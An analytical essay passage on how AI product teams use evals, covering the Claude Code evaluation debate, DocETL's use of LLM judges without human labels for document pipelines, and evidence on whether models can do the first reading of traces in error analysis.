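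Claude Code, a very successful product, started without much formal evaluation, but its makers added more as it grew. In a May 2025 interview, Latent Space's *Claude Code*, lead engineer Boris Cherny said that the team had chosen its method of searching code "mostly" on vibes, with some internal benchmarks. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that the team began with quick changes based on feedback and added evals later, first for narrow matters such as concision. By July 2026 the team had large internal and external suites and was building new evals from user complaints. When asked whether she could be sure that a change to the system prompt had improved the product, Cat Wu of the team told Willison that they didn't have complete confidence.

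On the podcast, Shankar replied that everyone was on the same side and that the critics were defining evals too narrowly. She said Claude Code relied on coding benchmarks Anthropic had already run on the underlying model. She was also willing to bet that the team monitored usage and collected complaints from colleagues, which she counted as a form of error analysis, though she admitted she didn't know. Husain added that coding agents are unusual because the developer is also the domain expert, and Shankar pointed out that doctors won't spend their days collecting bad medical advice from an AI.

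She also defended the practice in the essay *In Defense of AI Evals, for Everyone*. In the article she wrote with Gupta and colleagues, she says that everyone already does evals under other names. She accepts that a team can be less rigorous if the model's developer has already tested the task heavily, as with coding, or if the team has deep expertise and uses its own product constantly. She argues that most teams are in neither position, so telling beginners to skip evals harms them.

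Shankar defines evals broadly enough to include much of what her critics already do, which doesn't fully answer their objection. On the podcast she counted even A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on real users, as a form of evals. If listening to complaints counts too, then hardly any successful team works without evals. But the critics doubted only that a team needs labelled datasets and judges, and under the two exceptions, some teams don't. The disagreement is therefore about how many teams fit the exceptions. Most probably don't, since few people building a medical or legal product are doctors or lawyers. But the article gives no data on this, and its authors teach a course for the teams that don't fit.

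By August 2026 the complaint had changed. Steve thinks most serious AI products now have evals, but many teams have never changed a decision because of them, and when a score goes from 0.71 to 0.74, nobody knows what either number means. He also cites Kiriti Badam, who has worked on many corporate AI products, on how hard it is to build a test set that covers everything customers will do. Shankar's procedure addresses these complaints better than her definition does. A judge built for a failure the team found in real traces, and has already tried to fix, produces a score that someone has a reason to act on. Steve suggests an easy test of whether a suite measures anything, in which the team puts back a fault it has already fixed and sees if the score moves.

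## DocETL and the dispute over how much to automate

DocETL, Shankar's document-analysis system, relies on an LLM judge without human labels from the user. This is surprising because Shankar tells teams to check every judge against human labels. She argues that DocETL's users have no labels to provide and that their tasks leave little for the judge to guess. The evidence mostly supports her when the judge only has to pick the best of several plans, but it is weaker on whether a judge can decide what counts as a good result.

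Nobody could check all of DocETL's output by reading the documents. In her November 2025 talk, Shankar describes a project that looks for racially coded language in court records. A single analysis covers 300 related cases of 1,500 pages each, or 135 million words.

### From one step to many

Journalists at Berkeley wanted to find patterns of misconduct in police records. These records are often hundreds of pages long and include court transcripts, internal affairs reports and medical examiners' files. With DocETL, a user can start by writing a prompt that asks for every instance of misconduct and the officer's name. Shankar, Parameswaran and Wu (2024), in *DocETL*, call this step a map. The system runs the prompt on each document separately and attaches the answers to that document. A reduce step then combines all the answers that share a value, such as an officer's name, into one summary.

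The names have to match across files first. If one file has "Officer Smith" and another has "J. Smith", the same person may end up with two incomplete summaries. A resolve step uses an LLM to decide whether the two names refer to the same officer and to choose one name for both.

A model that reads hundreds of pages at once tends to miss things, so an agent uses 13 general patterns to rewrite the user's step into smaller ones. One pattern splits a document into chunks, processes each chunk with some of the surrounding text, and combines the results. Another first runs a map step that keeps only the relevant material. In a third, called gleaning, a validator reads the output and points out what is missing, such as a second officer, and the first model tries again.

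None of these patterns always helps. At the reading-group session recorded in *[Paper Club] DocETL*, Eugene Yan, who presented the paper, said he had once removed chunking from a pipeline and improved its results by 20 to 50%. Shankar replied that this was why DocETL needed to try many plans automatically.

To choose between plans, a validation agent writes a judging prompt based on the task and some sample outputs. The prompt could be used, for example, to check whether a summary includes every instance of misconduct in the original document. If the agent finds the current output satisfactory, DocETL leaves the step alone. Otherwise it runs each candidate plan on a sample of documents, and the agent rates the outputs on a numerical scale. DocETL then compares the six plans with the best average ratings in pairs and uses the one with the most wins. Six plans need only 15 comparisons, while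 100 would need 4,950.

### What the misconduct test measured

For a sample of 227 police documents, the optimiser considered over 200 variants of the pipeline. This took about 20 minutes and cost about $100, mostly because the validation agents had to read long documents. The chosen pipeline cost $1.35 to run. Spending $100 to choose it makes sense only for a much larger collection, which the journalists had. Their project had already spent over $50,000 processing its records.

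Shankar and colleagues compared four pipelines. The starting pipeline found the officers in each document, matched their names, and summarised the full documents for each officer. The second extracted a short summary of each officer's misconduct first, so the last step had less text to process. The third also extracted the type of misconduct. The fourth, which DocETL selected, added chunking, surrounding context and a round of gleaning.

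| Share of outputs that passed | Starting pipeline | Summaries first | Summaries and types | DocETL's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names a specific officer | 84% | 93% | 89% | 87% |
| Gives a date and location | 67% | 10% | 91% | 92% |
| Describes each instance extensively | 42% | 78% | 76% | 80% |
| Average | 64% | 60% | 85% | 86% |
| Cost of one run | $2.24 | $0.55 | $0.55 | $1.35 |

The pipeline DocETL chose scored 1.34 times as high as the starting pipeline on average. But the third pipeline scored almost as high for less than half the price, so chunking and gleaning added very little here. The documents averaged 12,500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and the chunks held 12,840, so a document of average length fit in one chunk. Chunking may matter more for the 2% of documents that were too long for the model to read at once.

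GPT-4o-mini, which also ran the pipelines, judged over 1,500 outputs on the three criteria. One of the authors then checked 100 outputs on each of the first two criteria and 50 on the third, and agreed with the model 96%, 97% and 92% of the time. The 96% figure is less impressive than it looks because about 88% of the outputs passed the first criterion, which concerned names, so a judge that passed every output would have agreed with a person nearly that often. The other two figures are more convincing because about a third of the outputs failed those criteria.

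The bigger problem is that all three criteria apply only to officers the pipeline found. If it missed an officer, none of the scores would fall, even though the journalists had asked for every instance.

At the Paper Club, Shankar herself called this "a very weak evaluation", because the task had no correct answers to compare with. The criteria came from people who looked at outputs and decided what they wanted, such as real names instead of made-up labels like "Officer A", or dates and locations in a summary. Shankar said criteria found this way don't necessarily reflect how well the LLM did the task. Her team was already redoing the evaluation on datasets with human labels.

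### The published results

The 2025 journal version of *DocETL*, by Shankar, Chambers and colleagues, reports accuracy gains of 21–80% over strong baselines on four tasks. These figures are smaller but much better supported than those in the preprint, which reported outputs 1.34 to 4.6 times better. The preprint's largest multiples came from counting the distinct quotes and games in a report on video-game reviews, and a longer report can score well on those counts without being more accurate.

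One of the new tasks was to find 41 types of clause in 50 legal contracts that experts had labelled. DocETL replaced the single prompt with 21 parallel prompts, each looking for one to three related types. Its F1 score, which combines the share of extracted clauses that were right with the share of clauses found, was 21.4% higher than LOTUS's, the best of the competing LLM systems. The 21 prompts also found 67% more of the clauses than DocETL's single prompt.

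The 80% gain comes from a task that matched medical articles to a standard list of drug reactions. DocETL scored 0.371 and LOTUS 0.206 on a measure close to the share of correct reactions that appeared in each system's top 25 guesses. According to the labels, then, DocETL still missed well over half of the correct reactions. But when Shankar and colleagues inspected the results, they found many labelled reactions that the articles never discussed, and some real ones that the annotators had missed.

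### Does the judge need human labels?

Yan asked at the Paper Club whether the validation agent needed labelled outputs to write its judging prompt. Shankar said no, and that DocETL didn't support them "because nobody has ever come to us with labeled examples". The agent also creates new steps when it rewrites a pipeline, and nobody could have labelled their outputs beforehand. Yan disagreed and wanted a seed set of human labels, an idea central to AlignEval, the app he had built after reading about EvalGen. Shankar said EvalGen had grown out of the search for a way to build DocETL's validation agents.

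Shankar's answer is a good reason not to require labels before someone can use the system, but it doesn't show that labels are unnecessary. People come without labels because labelling takes work, and 16 grades per task had been enough for EvalGen. Shankar said her team was exploring a version that would ask the user to label a few outputs whenever the agent created a new step, so the two positions were close.

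Another participant asked why anyone should trust an automatically written judge for the whole pipeline. Shankar said she too had been "very skeptical". The journalists' task helped change her mind, because they had defined misconduct in the prompt and an LLM could easily tell whether one output extracted more names than another. She was also persuaded when the optimiser immediately improved results for the people doing the work.

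The first reason is incomplete because a longer list of names is better only if the names are real, and the journalists had complained that some were not. The second is stronger, but it relies on human judgment. She trusted the automatic judge partly because people who knew the records found the results useful.

The revised paper has a better test. Shankar and colleagues generated 30 plans for the contract task, had GPT-4o-mini rank them without labels, and compared the ranking with the plans' actual F1 scores. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.642, which means GPT-4o-mini put roughly 82% of pairs in the right order. Six of the plans were broken because the agent had left the document out of the prompt. If GPT-4o-mini ranked those six last, it correctly ordered about three quarters of the pairs among the other 24 plans.

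That is good enough for choosing a plan, because picking the second-best one does little harm. But a ranking doesn't show whether the best plan finds 50% of the clauses or 90%. Someone has to label a sample to find that out, so Yan was right about the final check even if DocETL can search for plans without labels. The same model may also overlook the same mistakes when writing a plan and when judging it. Shankar and her coauthors acknowledge this risk and are exploring remedies, including letting users supply labels.

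She seems to have moved somewhat closer to Yan's position since then. In a 2025 Vanishing Gradients episode about processing millions of documents, she advised that people review the first 50 to 100 traces.

How much checking a pipeline needs also depends on what happens when it fails. Eugene Cheah, another participant, pointed out that the journalists could ignore documents on which the pipeline failed, because they still had the successful ones and a person would read the results. A wrong answer from a customer help desk would do more harm. The journalists could ignore many failures in this way, but not all. The group also discussed what would happen if the resolve step merged two officers called Eugene, so that one got blamed for the other's offence. A journalist reading the combined summary might not notice the mistake.

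### Whether a model can do the first reading

In the police project, people read outputs and a model did most of the judging. Shankar has been much stricter about automation in product evals. On Lenny's Podcast in 2025, she said that an LLM asked to take the first notes on a trace usually reports that the trace looks good, because it lacks the context to notice a bad product experience. The host, Lenny Rachitsky, asked whether an agent could eventually do it if it had that context. "Oh, no. No, no, no," she said. She then qualified her answer, saying that an LLM suited some parts of error analysis, but that free-form note-taking was not one of them "right now."

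Her first answer rules out even a future agent that has the context, while her restatement covers only current agents. The reason she gave supports only the restatement. Her example was a virtual tour that the leasing assistant made up. Husain caught the error because he knew the property had no virtual tours. If a company gave an agent the list of tours, the agent would probably catch the error too.

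Her own research on criteria drift offers a better argument for her "no". When the leasing assistant politely let a customer leave, Husain decided that this was a failure. If nobody at the company had considered the case before, an agent could not have found the answer in any document. More product knowledge would not have settled it, because someone still had to decide what the company wanted.

This second reason should last longer than the first, but it covers fewer traces. Once Husain has made the decision and written it down, it becomes product knowledge that a model can apply to the next thousand conversations. A person is needed again when a trace contains something new. In the journalists' project, for example, they could define misconduct beforehand, but they only learned that they wanted dates and locations by reading summaries.

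### What the 2026 evidence adds

The research group Epoch AI has tested models on work its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards it applies to people. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models averaged 65%. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores, met the standard for an employee.

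These tasks mostly test whether a model can do the work rather than judge it, and the scores don't show whether a model fell short because it lacked context or had poor judgment. But they suggest that a team shouldn't take a model's benchmark scores as evidence that it can read traces as well as an expert.

Husain (2026), in *The Revenge of the Data Scientist*, lists "Automating Too Much" as one of five main pitfalls in evals, and follows it with a slide whose only text is "Not Yet". This is closer to Shankar's restatement than to her first answer, because it implies that people are needed with current models but may not be with later ones.

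A model that could learn one person's standards from a few examples would weaken the second reason too. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) had 32 trained annotators compare pairs of chatbot answers and choose one or neither. They gave an LLM up to eight of an annotator's earlier judgments and asked it to predict that annotator's other choices. When the examples included the annotator's spoken explanations, their recommended set-up correctly predicted 58.1% of choices about which answer was less harmful and 55.8% of choices about which was more helpful. Without any examples, the same model got 48.2% and 50.0%.

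This improvement is real but small. The method did not significantly beat guessing each person's most frequent answer. It did capture some individual differences, since it matched about 36% of the judgments in which an annotator disagreed with the majority, and predicting the majority's answer would have missed all of them. Explanations helped more than records of what the annotators clicked, which often made the predictions worse. That fits Husain and Shankar's advice to write a critique with every label.

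The result doesn't settle much about current models, because the newest ones in the study, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are well over a year old. He and colleagues also never asked the annotators to judge the same pair twice, so nobody knows how well even a perfect simulation could do. A model that copied someone's past judgments exactly would also keep applying the old standard after that person had changed their mind.

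Shankar's later systems automate more of the work around the person's decision. In her November 2025 talk, she groups BARGAIN and Task Cascades with DocETL as work on how data systems can reason over text, and describes the aim as running pipelines accurately and cheaply. She lists DocWrangler, which won an award at UIST 2025, separately, as work on how users steer and debug such systems. Her 2026 error-analysis software and Attune automate more, choosing which traces to show and proposing criteria, but in both a person still decides what counts as a failure.

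This position is more moderate than "no, no, no" and easier to defend. A team can also test it on its own product. The team could give an agent the company's policies and records and have it take notes on 100 traces that an expert has read separately. The expert would then review the notes that only the agent made. If the expert accepts many of them, and the agent missed few of the problems the expert noted, the team can leave more of the first reading to the agent.
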